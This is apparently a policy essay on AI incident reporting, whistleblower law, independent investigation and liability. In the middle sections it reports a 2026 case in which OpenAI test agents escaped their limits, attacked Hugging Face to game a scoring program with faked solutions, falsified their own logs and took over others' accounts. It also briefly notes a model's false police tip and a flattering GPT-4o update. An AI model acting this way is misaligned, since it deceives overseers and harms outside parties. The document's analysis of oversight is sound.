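Speaking out can be expensive for AI staff. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because those laws protect people who report illegal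 acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the danger must meet the law's narrow definition of catastrophic, and an engineer who expects an agent to break into one company's servers could not be sure that it would qualify.

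In the EU, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws that they learn of through their work, and the AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of the Act. The reporter needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the directive covers it. So an employee in Dublin who told the AI Office about another escape like the one in July would probably be protected even if a court later decided that the Act doesn't apply to testing. If an employer dismisses someone who made a report, the employer must prove that it had other reasons. The directive's main gap is that it doesn't protect people who report a danger that breaks no EU rule.

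In the United States, the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill that gap. The bill went to committee after its introduction in May 2025. A paper also titled *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) compares it with good practice elsewhere. Under the bill, an employee would have to show only that the disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the employer's retaliation. A successful claimant could get the job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation.

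| | California (SB 53) | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees who assess or manage critical safety risks | Current and former staff, contractors and others with a work connection | Current and former employees, independent contractors |
| Danger that breaks no law | Only if catastrophic | Generally not | Yes, if substantial and specific |
| Telling the public | Not covered | Covered in some cases, such as imminent danger | Not covered |
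| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force, with cover for AI Act breaches due from August 2026 | Pending |

The bill's wording is weak because it covers a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger rather than the danger itself. Suppose an engineer warns that test agents can reach the internet, and the company sets up a committee to investigate. If the engineer then tells a regulator and is fired, the company can argue that it had responded appropriately and that the bill therefore doesn't protect the engineer. Gitau and colleagues would remove the phrase, since the law for federal employees has worked without it for decades. They also note that the bill omits violations of state law, so it wouldn't protect someone who reported a breach of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A dismissed employee on a work visa could still have to leave the country, and the law on unvested shares is unsettled.

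Proving retaliation is difficult too. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and cited a separate allegation, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Gitau and colleagues propose that the law presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a disclosure, unless the employer can show otherwise. This would make the employer, which has most of the records, produce the evidence. But a worker who expects to be fired for poor performance could also gain some leverage by filing a complaint first, which is a reason to let employers rebut the presumption.

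Gitau and colleagues campaign for the bill, and one of their proposed amendments would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. This exception would need tight limits, because a public account of how agents escaped could teach attackers the same method. The case for protecting confidential disclosures to regulators or Congress is stronger, because they carry much less of this risk.

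In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also has a section on retaliation. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, citing Semafor, reports that senators from both parties were negotiating a separate AI safety bill in September, and that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a main reason for it.

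### Researchers outside the company

Outside researchers don't work for the developer, so they need protection from account closures and lawsuits rather than from being fired. To find a flaw, they often have to try to get around a model's safeguards, which the developer's terms of use may forbid. US laws on computer hacking and copyright add to the risk.

Since 2022, the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But this policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it may not cover research on flaws unrelated to security. Longpre and colleagues want developers to promise legal protection that would cover such research. A company can narrow or withdraw its promise, though, while a law would bind every developer.

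Evaluators who test models by agreement with a developer fall between the two groups. They may see that the developer has reported only its best results, or has designed a test to make a model look less capable than it is. But under the federal bill, they count as employees of their own organisation, not of the developer. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. That would cover organisations such as METR and Redwood Research when they investigate an incident at a developer's invitation.

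The usual remedies for retaliation would still fit evaluators poorly. Back pay is little use to an organisation whose main loss is access to the next model. A law could forbid developers to end access because of a protected disclosure, but a developer could decline to invite the organisation again. Only a legal requirement for independent testing would remove the pressure this puts on evaluators.

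### The case for a safe harbour

Whistleblowers and outside researchers make silence riskier for a company. A safe harbour, which raises d in the model, reduces or waives the penalty for those who report promptly and in good faith.

Kolt and colleagues argue that developers hold back from reporting because a report could reveal trade secrets, damage the company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits, and a company that reports alone takes these risks while its competitors don't. They therefore propose legal protection, modelled on safe harbours in environmental and financial regulation, for companies that take part in a reporting system. Other developers would receive reports without the company's name, but government would see who sent them. Companies that misreported deliberately or negligently would face penalties. Developers would receive safety information only if they contributed their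 own.

Some of these researchers were working at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from such protection. But their proposal combines the safe harbour with sanctions for false reports, so it isn't simply a request for leniency. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends piloting safe harbours for candid, early reports, alongside wider duties to report and investigate. A pilot makes sense because nobody knows how likely AI incidents are to come out without a report, and the penalty reduction needed to encourage reporting depends on that likelihood.

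Some protection is especially important in voluntary systems. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* criticises SAFE, an August 2026 proposal for reporting incidents caused by AI agents. SAFE asks companies to send a confidential report within four business days and publish preliminary findings within 30, but it offers no immunity and no independent body to hold the data. If both d and F are zero, comparing costs would never lead a company to report, because L would have to be less than qL and q is at most 1. A company might still join for the sake of its reputation or out of concern for others.

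### What a safe harbour takes from victims and regulators

A safe harbour could also protect a company from claims by people it has harmed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, discusses a proposed framework for frontier AI that uses liability for severe harms as a backstop, with "no blanket safe harbor". In the institute's view, this liability would give the other obligations their force.

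The model supports much of this objection. Suppose the $10 million cost of an incident consists of $2 million in penalties, $5 million in compensation to victims, and $3 million in repairs and lost customers. A regulator that waives its penalties reduces that cost by only $2 million. If the law also cancelled the victims' claims, the victims would get nothing and the reduction would be $7 million, which is less than the necessary $7.8 million, so the company would still save money by keeping quiet.

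A combination of measures works better. Suppose stronger whistleblower laws raised the chance of discovery to 0.5, and the regulator waived its $2 million in penalties while victims kept their claims. Reporting would then cost less on average than concealment once the penalty for concealment exceeded $6 million.

Immunity can make companies less careful, but only in some cases. A company that would have hidden an incident expected to pay $2.2 million. With a discount of $7.8 million from the full $10 million, it would pay the same amount for reporting, so its incentive to prevent incidents would not change. A penalty for not reporting, if large enough to force a report, would give it a much stronger incentive because it would pay the full $10 million. If an incident would have come out anyway, like a car crash on a busy street, the discount has no benefit.

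The case for a safe harbour is therefore strongest for near misses and for control incidents that harmed nobody outside the company, because no victim loses a claim and the public would otherwise probably never hear of the event. ASRS is limited in much the same way, since it excludes accidents.

Regulators also need safeguards against companies that report only to escape punishment. A company that leaves out an important fact, as Cruise did, should lose the reduction in penalties it would get for reporting. Repeat offenders should lose it too, as they do in aviation. Reporting should reduce only penalties, so that a regulator can still order a company to repair or withdraw an unsafe system.

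### Protecting the report but not the facts

The patient safety act offers a possible compromise for incidents that do harm people. It protects the hospital's report and analysis but not the evidence behind them. Its text in the U.S. Code excludes medical records, billing and discharge information, any other original record, and anything the hospital collects or keeps separately. Sending a copy of such a record to a patient safety organisation doesn't make it privileged.

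Suppose the United States had a similar rule for AI, and the man who ended up in intensive care sued the supplier of the triage model. He could obtain his medical record, the score the model gave him, the log showing that his breathing rate was missing, and the date of the update. His lawyers could question the engineers. But they could not obtain the report in which the supplier explained why its tests had missed the fault. They would have to hire an expert to work this out, which might cost more than the case was worth.

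This burden is heavier for AI than for most medical errors. Another doctor can often understand a patient's chart, but an expert may learn little from a model's logs without access to the model. The victim would therefore need a right to have an expert test the version of the model that caused the harm.

The compromise also fails if the facts exist only inside the protected file. Fierce Healthcare's *HHS clarifies Patient Safety Quality Improvement Act requirements* describes government guidance on this kind of abuse by healthcare providers. Some kept records only in their protected system and refused to disclose them. Others created records for an outside authority, destroyed the originals and claimed privilege for the remaining copy. An AI company could do the same more easily, because it decides which logs to keep and where. A law would have to require the company to preserve the original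 logs and the relevant model version outside the protected system.

The Eleventh Circuit's *In re Baycare Medical Group, Inc* (2024) shows how a company can keep its internal safety analyses separate from the reports it must file by law. BayCare, a Florida hospital group, kept its analyses of safety complaints in a secure database. When state law required it to report a serious injury within 15 days, it wrote a new report on the state's website and stored its copy elsewhere. A trial judge ordered BayCare to hand over the internal files because it also used them for purposes such as risk management. The appeals court told the judge to reconsider, holding that files can be privileged even if reporting to a patient safety organisation is not their sole purpose.

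An AI developer could work in the same way, giving the facts to a regulator in an open report and its frank analysis to a neutral body. But the BayCare case also shows a drawback. A surgeon whom BayCare had dismissed after surgical errors claimed discrimination, and she wanted the files to show that colleagues who made errors had kept their jobs. An AI whistleblower might likewise need a company's incident files to prove that others who missed deadlines or broke rules were not dismissed. An AI privilege would need an exception for such claims.

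Courts have also disagreed about what the act protects. Presnell on Privileges' *Appellate Court Rejects PSQIA Work-Product Privilege for Hospital's Event Report* (2020) describes a ruling that denied the privilege to an event report and a root-cause analysis, the kinds of document a hospital would expect it to cover. In a later Pennsylvania case, a trial judge ordered a hospital to produce documents, and the appeals court found that the federal act protected some of them but a similar state law protected none. Faben, Melamed and Stoltzfus Nankerville (2024), in *An Uncertain Privilege Is No Privilege At All*, argue that courts and litigants have misunderstood the act. The incentive model shows why an uncertain privilege can fail to encourage reporting. If a company's lawyers think a court has only a 50% chance of upholding a protection worth $7.8 million, they will value it at $3.9 million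 and advise silence.

Even a privilege of this kind that companies could rely on would remove only the risk that a candid analysis becomes the best evidence against them. They would still have to pay for the harm. The privilege should therefore make the reports that companies do file more honest, without persuading many companies to report incidents they could hide. To learn about those incidents, regulators would still need a legal duty to report, a serious penalty for concealment, and employees who can safely reveal what their company left out.

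## Investigating an incident and acting on the findings

Even an honest report mostly describes what happened. Finding out why takes an investigation, and aviation has the best-developed system for this. Aviation inspired the creators of public AI incident databases, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI has no equivalent of aviation's specialist investigators.

### How the NTSB investigates air accidents

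In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil air accidents and some serious accidents on roads, railways and water. It has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. This matters because investigators may have to conclude that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which belongs to that department, made a mistake in approving an aircraft design, licensing a pilot or running air traffic control. But the NTSB's independence has political limits. The president nominates its five members, and in 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice chair, whose term had not ended.

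The law lets NTSB investigators enter an accident site, take away wreckage, copy records and issue subpoenas. The agency publishes most of the evidence it collects, but it is not allowed to release cockpit voice recordings and can release only the relevant parts of a transcript.

No agency can employ an expert on every engine and aircraft, so the NTSB invites organisations to join an investigation as "parties". The FAA takes part by right, and the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union usually join. Parties send engineers, who work under the NTSB's direction, but may not send lawyers or insurers. They can propose conclusions, but only the board's members decide the probable cause.

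This arrangement gives a manufacturer a chance to influence the investigation of its own product. The NTSB's main defence is its power to expel a party. In April 2018, it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had released information about the crash without approval. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw.

Federal law forbids anyone to use the NTSB's report, including its finding of probable cause, as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Lawyers may use the investigators' factual reports, so a victim's family can use the measurements but has to prove the cause separately. Companies therefore have less reason to dispute the analysis.

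The NTSB can't order anyone to act on its recommendations. When it addresses one to the transportation secretary, the secretary must reply within 90 days with a timetable or reasons for refusing. The NTSB rates the replies it gets and publishes the status of each recommendation. In 2017, it asked six carmakers to prevent drivers from using driver assistance systems in conditions they weren't designed for. By early 2020, all but Tesla had replied, and the NTSB could say publicly that Tesla had ignored the recommendation because it had tracked the replies.

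### Looking beyond the immediate trigger

In March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. If investigators had stopped at that finding, they would have recommended only replacing the driver.

The NTSB went further, as root-cause analysis requires, and found problems that replacing the driver would not have fixed. The software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber also rarely checked the recordings of its safety drivers and had not properly assessed the risks of its testing.

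Aviation investigators often sort such causes with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which has four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that made it likely, poor supervision, and decisions by the organisation. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this approach to AI agents. They divide causes into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent. They include training data, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the software that connects the model to its tools.
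- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task and surroundings, such as an unclear request, a tool that isn't working or a web page with hidden instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible faults in what the agent did. It may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, chosen badly or carried out a good choice incorrectly.

The first two groups of causes usually lead to the third, which is the last step before the harm. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe behaviour and don't claim that agents think as people do.

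### The framework applied to one failure

In one example from Ezell and colleagues, a customer support agent looks up past orders before it gives advice. The order system limits how many requests it accepts, so the agent sometimes can't retrieve the order and gives generic advice instead. Suppose a customer asks which charger to buy for a laptop, and the agent recommends a common model that damages the battery.

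The retailer could blame the order system and raise the limit, but an investigator would also want to know why the agent didn't ask the customer which laptop it was. The table lists some possible causes and the records needed to test them.

| Group | Possible cause | Record that would test it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | The order system refused the request | The tool's error codes and their times | Raise the limit |
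| System | The scaffolding dropped the error message, so the model received an empty reply | Logs of what the scaffolding received and passed on | Pass on the error |
| System | The system prompt told the agent always to recommend a product | The prompt and its change log | Tell the agent to ask when it lacks information |
| Cognitive | The model read the error as meaning that the customer had no past orders | The model's inputs and written reasoning | Test the model on such errors |
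| Cognitive | The model recognised that it lacked the order and guessed anyway | The model's written reasoning and final answer | Block recommendations without an order or a customer's answer |

Several of these causes could apply at once. The retailer probably has the order system's records, while the developer has the model's written reasoning and the details of its training, so neither could complete the table alone. The written reasoning also isn't fully reliable evidence, because it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer.

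Ezell and colleagues recommend that an initial report include the exact version of the model and system, basic facts about the tools, and logs with private information removed. Developers and deployers should keep the full logs, training documentation and change logs for investigators who ask for them.

Keeping full logs costs money and threatens users' privacy. In 2025, Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could have nothing stored. Anthropic took about two months to discover its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. If a customer's agent had sent the tip and nobody had flagged it, a 30-day log would have been deleted by then. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing logs longer for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend money, which seems a reasonable compromise.

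Good records may still leave the cause uncertain. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that it had become excessively flattering. The company suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together caused the problem. Testing every combination of five changes would require training and comparing 32 versions of the model.

### Why replaying a failure is hard

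An engineer can often find an ordinary software bug by repeating the steps that led to it. But AI models usually choose their outputs partly at random, so the same request can produce a different result. Suppose an agent took 50 steps before an incident and a rerun has a 98% chance of making the same choice at each step. The chance of repeating the whole sequence is 0.98^50, or about 36%, and for 200 steps it is about 2%.

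Investigators can instead restart the model many times from one point in the log and change a single condition. If the support agent asked about the laptop in 90 of 100 runs when it saw the error message, but in only 5 of 100 when it didn't, the missing message would be a likely cause. This works only if the investigators have the same version of the model, the same settings and a realistic copy of its surroundings. These can be hard to recreate because developers often replace models, and websites and other agents change too.

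These problems all arose in the Hugging Face case, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model responsible for about 95% of the activity. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from questioning or rerunning the model. The incident would also have been hard to reproduce because about 1,200 agents had influenced one another.

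The records were not fully reliable either. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had deliberately made the log show a false result. The cases found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. The best protection is to keep a second record that the agents can't access. Without one, investigators can compare separate sources. METR and Redwood Research took 100 messages from the agents' message board and looked for the action that had sent each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

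### The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI invited the investigators, though no law required it to. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They published their report on 26 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

OpenAI chose the period to investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the evidence came from 7 July or later. The agreement's seven questions covered which models were involved, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

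The agreement excluded several questions that matter more for oversight:

- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern
- the agents' earlier message boards, which they had used in training since May
- the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs were adequate

The investigators received the agents' messages and files from the board, along with the raw reasoning in the transcripts. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request other data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

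Investigators concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated program would score their test, so that they could get it to accept faked solutions. Many of the test's tasks were impossible, which encouraged cheating. A developer can act on this finding by checking that tasks have a solution before giving them to agents.

Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. This weakens the case that California's law required OpenAI to report the agents' deception, because OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program. It doesn't settle the question, because the program and the logs belonged to OpenAI.

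The report's main conclusion about oversight is that developers should bring in independent researchers early. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. It did not judge whether OpenAI had reported the incident properly or supervised its agents well, because those questions were out of scope.

### How independent the inquiry was

Some readers objected that OpenAI had imposed restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. They wanted a neutral body to have the same access and the same control over what it publishes as the NTSB, with a law requiring this if companies refused.

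The comparison supports much of this criticism.

| | NTSB air accident investigation | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Federal law | Agreement with the company |
| Questions | Chosen by the NTSB | Seven agreed questions, in a period chosen by OpenAI |
| Evidence | Subpoena power | Requests to the company |
| Usual or actual length | Often a year or more | Six days on site, published after four weeks |
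| Publication | Decided by the NTSB, within legal limits | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
| Follow-up | Public tracking of recommendations | None |

OpenAI limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30, although the investigators' private report to the company had more than 100. It also removed some information about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators say that, except where their report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but readers cannot verify this.

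METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. NTSB investigators don't face this problem because they don't need an invitation.

The volume of evidence also limited the investigation. Many transcripts were far too long to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between datasets. The investigators didn't catch either mistake for some time. They saw no sign that the agents were lying but couldn't rule it out.

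The investigators first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they described the gaps and asked for more, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196. A company that wanted to hide the scale of the incident would probably not have done this. The inquiry is therefore good evidence of what the agents did during that week, but it provides little evidence of why OpenAI failed to stop them.

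METR had described a more thorough inquiry the day before it reached the agreement. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR said investigators should be able to run every model involved, search the training data for similar behaviour and interview staff. In the deepest investigations, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR expected this to take weeks or months.

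METR's later agreement with Anthropic comes closer to this. It covers incidents in which models had been told they were in a simulation but actually had internet access. The agreement runs for eight weeks, with a possible extension, and includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, could have refused to take part.

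### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. The outside investigators had not seen it in advance and did not check its claims.

The report describes another missed warning. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board during a hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents caused the outage whose significance OpenAI's leaders didn't recognise. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

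Its plan has four parts:

- **Security and containment.** OpenAI will restrict network access, isolate the agents' work more strictly and regularly test these defences.
- **Monitoring.** It will improve alerts and monitor the models' written reasoning.
- **Alignment.** It will try to reduce such behaviour through changes in training, and audit models for it.
- **Incident response.** It will bring its response to incidents under central control.

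In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) notes that OpenAI says it has already made many changes, including closer monitoring of reasoning and tool use. The company did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents, and its report contains less technical evidence than Hugging Face's.

The fourth part addresses the June decision most directly, because somebody had seen the problem but had no instruction to stop the test. A useful commitment would specify who can stop a test and which signs require them to. It would also need a deadline and someone outside the company to check it. The EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI what it changed, but no public list like the NTSB's shows which promises the company has kept.

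### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, GovAI recommended seven changes to EU and US state reporting laws. The table pairs each change with a gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed.

| Recommendation | Gap in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The public learned in August about warning signs from May |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Lawyers disagree on whether EU law applied to a test |
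| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | The outside inquiry depended on OpenAI's invitation |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose model was responsible |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Most transcripts lacked some of the agents' activity |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | California's law offers no reduced penalty for candour |
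| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | EU law doesn't require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry |

The rule on preserving data should probably come first, because investigators can't recover a log that a company has deleted. Preserving data is also cheap compared with an investigation, and a regulator could require it before anyone agrees on what counts as a serious incident.

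Tracing agents will be harder. Developers could attach an identifier to an agent's network traffic, but an agent that has escaped its limits may use other people's accounts, as OpenAI's did. People who run open-weight models could also remove the identifier. Identifiers would mostly help with accidents at companies that follow the rules, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that such accidents are common enough to justify using them.

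The cost of the third recommendation will depend on how "sufficiently serious" is defined. If the test were actual harm, nobody would have investigated the May warnings. A better test might be whether agents had broken out of their intended limits in a way that could recur elsewhere. An independent body could then choose which of these cases to pursue.

### Separating investigation from liability in the EU

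Under the AI Act, the authorities that receive incident reports can also impose penalties. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that providers of high-risk systems must investigate an incident but have no specific duty to report the results. A company worried about penalties could therefore send a brief notice and keep its analysis private unless an authority asked for it.

The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis argues that the EU should instead separate incident reporting from liability and give investigations to independent authorities. He makes this case in *Incident reporting and investigation under the AI Act* (2026), an article on the lessons of aviation that Ansari (2026) cites in *Beyond Training*.

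European aviation already works this way. An earlier EU directive (available on Lexploria) made preventing future accidents the "sole objective" of an investigation. Under the current regulation (reproduced by Gibraltar Laws), aviation regulators can take part and receive safety information without affecting the investigation's independence. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) adds that nobody may use the information collected in major investigations to punish individuals or sue companies. However, a court or other competent authority can order disclosure if the benefits outweigh the harm to safety.

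This would encourage AI engineers to speak frankly. It would also let investigators criticise the AI Office or a national authority if it had approved a weak safety plan or ignored an earlier report.

The main objection is that victims could lose evidence. The AI Act gives individuals no right to sue for breaches of it, so an injured person has to rely on other laws. Investigators could reduce this risk by publishing the facts and protecting only their analysis and the confidential interviews, as in the United States. The authorities would also need to run their own inquiry when they suspect an offence. The US Air Force often conducts two investigations of a serious crash, a confidential one for safety and a public one that can be used in legal proceedings. Running two investigations costs more, but it prevents a company from avoiding punishment simply by cooperating with the safety investigators.

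### Trade secrets, national security and scarce experts

Investigators need to see information that developers guard closely. OpenAI cited intellectual property as its reason for limiting quotations from the models' reasoning. Training methods are among its most valuable secrets, but they may also be the cause of an incident. Ezell and colleagues suggest secure access on the company's premises. An independent body could then see everything, including what it had to withhold from the public. Importantly, that body would decide what to publish instead of the company. The NTSB's treatment of cockpit recordings shows that investigators can keep sensitive evidence private and still explain an accident.

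Some investigations may raise national security concerns. A complete account of how AI agents broke into a company could help an attacker do the same, and some incidents may involve models that armed forces or intelligence agencies use. Investigators would need security clearances for those cases, and could publish recommendations without the technical details. Governments can also use secrecy to hide embarrassing failures, so a separate official should review each decision to withhold information and publish the general reason for it.

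The shortage of experts may be the hardest problem to solve. Few people can analyse a frontier model's training, and most of them work for developers or for organisations that depend on developers for access. The NTSB's party system would partly help, since a developer's engineers could explain its model while independent investigators directed the work. Engineers from competing companies would know more than most officials, but a developer would rightly object to showing its methods to competitors.

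An independent body couldn't investigate every incident. *Robot Accident Investigation* explains that airlines and hospitals conduct most investigations themselves, in days or weeks instead of months or years. AI developers could also investigate routine failures themselves, using a common method and keeping the records for inspection, while the independent body investigated a few serious cases each year.

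Even those few investigations would be expensive if they resembled the one at OpenAI. The body would need its own budget for computing, since relying on free credits from the company under investigation would weaken its independence. It would also need AI models from another developer to help read the logs, so OpenAI, for example, might have to let a rival's model process OpenAI's secrets on OpenAI's premises.

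## Who pays and who is punished when an AI system fails

If a patient ends up in intensive care because a triage model failed, he has to bring a civil claim to get compensation. He must prove that somebody is legally responsible for his injury. An investigation can explain why the model failed, but it doesn't pay for his care, and any fines go to the state. Criminal law exists to punish, and prosecutors must normally prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

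### One injury and four possible defendants

Suppose the supplier built its triage product on a model licensed from another company. The man could then sue the model's developer, the supplier, the hospital, or the nurse who followed the ranking. What he has to prove depends on the kind of claim.

In a negligence claim, he must show that the defendant owed him a duty of care, was careless, and thereby caused him damage. Carelessness is often the hardest part to prove with software. American courts sometimes use the Hand formula, under which a defendant was careless if

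B < P × L

Here B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the supplier could have tested how its update handled missing values for $20,000, and skipping the test created a 1% chance of a $5 million injury. The expected loss was $50,000, more than the cost of the test, so the supplier was careless. If a reasonable engineer would have put the chance at 0.1%, the expected loss would have been $5,000, less than the cost of the test. The man would lose his case, even though his injury was just as severe.

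In a defective-product claim, an injured person must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused the injury, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. But American courts often judge a design by weighing its risks against the cost of a safer one, which brings the claim closer to negligence.

Under strict liability in its fullest form, the injured person would have to prove only that the activity caused the injury, not that there was carelessness or a defect. Courts have traditionally reserved this rule for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. The table shows what the injured person would have to prove if lawmakers extended the rule to AI developers and suppliers.

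| Defendant | Negligence | Defective product | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | It should have known that the model mishandled missing values | The model was a defective component | The model contributed to the injury |
| Supplier | It skipped a reasonable test of the update | The triage product was defective | The product caused the injury |
| Hospital | It installed the update without a trial run, or let a short-staffed shift rely on it | Usually no claim, since it didn't make the product | No claim, unless the law also covered deployers |
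| Nurse | The nurse missed signs that a competent nurse would have noticed | No claim | No claim |

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive makes software a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It does not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

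The man could sue the supplier and, if the model was defective, its developer. Each would be liable for the full amount, so he could collect all of it from whichever company could pay. If the manufacturer were outside the EU, he could sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. The hospital would be liable under these rules only if it had substantially modified the product. The night shift's mistakes wouldn't reduce what the supplier owed him, and the supplier couldn't limit its liability to him by contract.

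A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. That defence doesn't apply to software and updates that remain under the manufacturer's control, so the supplier couldn't argue that its model had worked well until the update. A recital, which guides how courts read the directive, adds that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm.

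Another defence, which may matter more for machine learning, protects a manufacturer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. The supplier would probably fail with this defence, since a simple test with missing values would have revealed the fault. A developer whose model behaved in a way no researcher had seen before would have a better chance. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude this defence, and may exclude it for further types of product if the public interest justifies it.

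The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier:

1. The man presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, such as a chart with a missing breathing rate and a low urgency score.
2. The court orders the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. It can require the supplier to present the evidence in an understandable form and can restrict who sees trade secrets.
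3. If the supplier doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
4. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such defects typically cause such injuries.
5. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the man needs to show only that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely.

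The supplier can try to rebut each presumption. The last step should help claimants most in countries where courts normally demand near certainty. It may change little in Ireland, where civil claimants already need to show only that their claim is more likely true than not.

The presumption about safety rules covers products that lack logging the law requires, so it will also become more useful when the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028.

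### Harm that the directive leaves out

Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. Property used only for work and any data used for work are excluded. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses are not grounds for a claim on their own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

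The new rules will also take time to have an effect. They apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, according to the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). The old directive continues to cover earlier products, though an update that substantially modifies a system can make it a new product.

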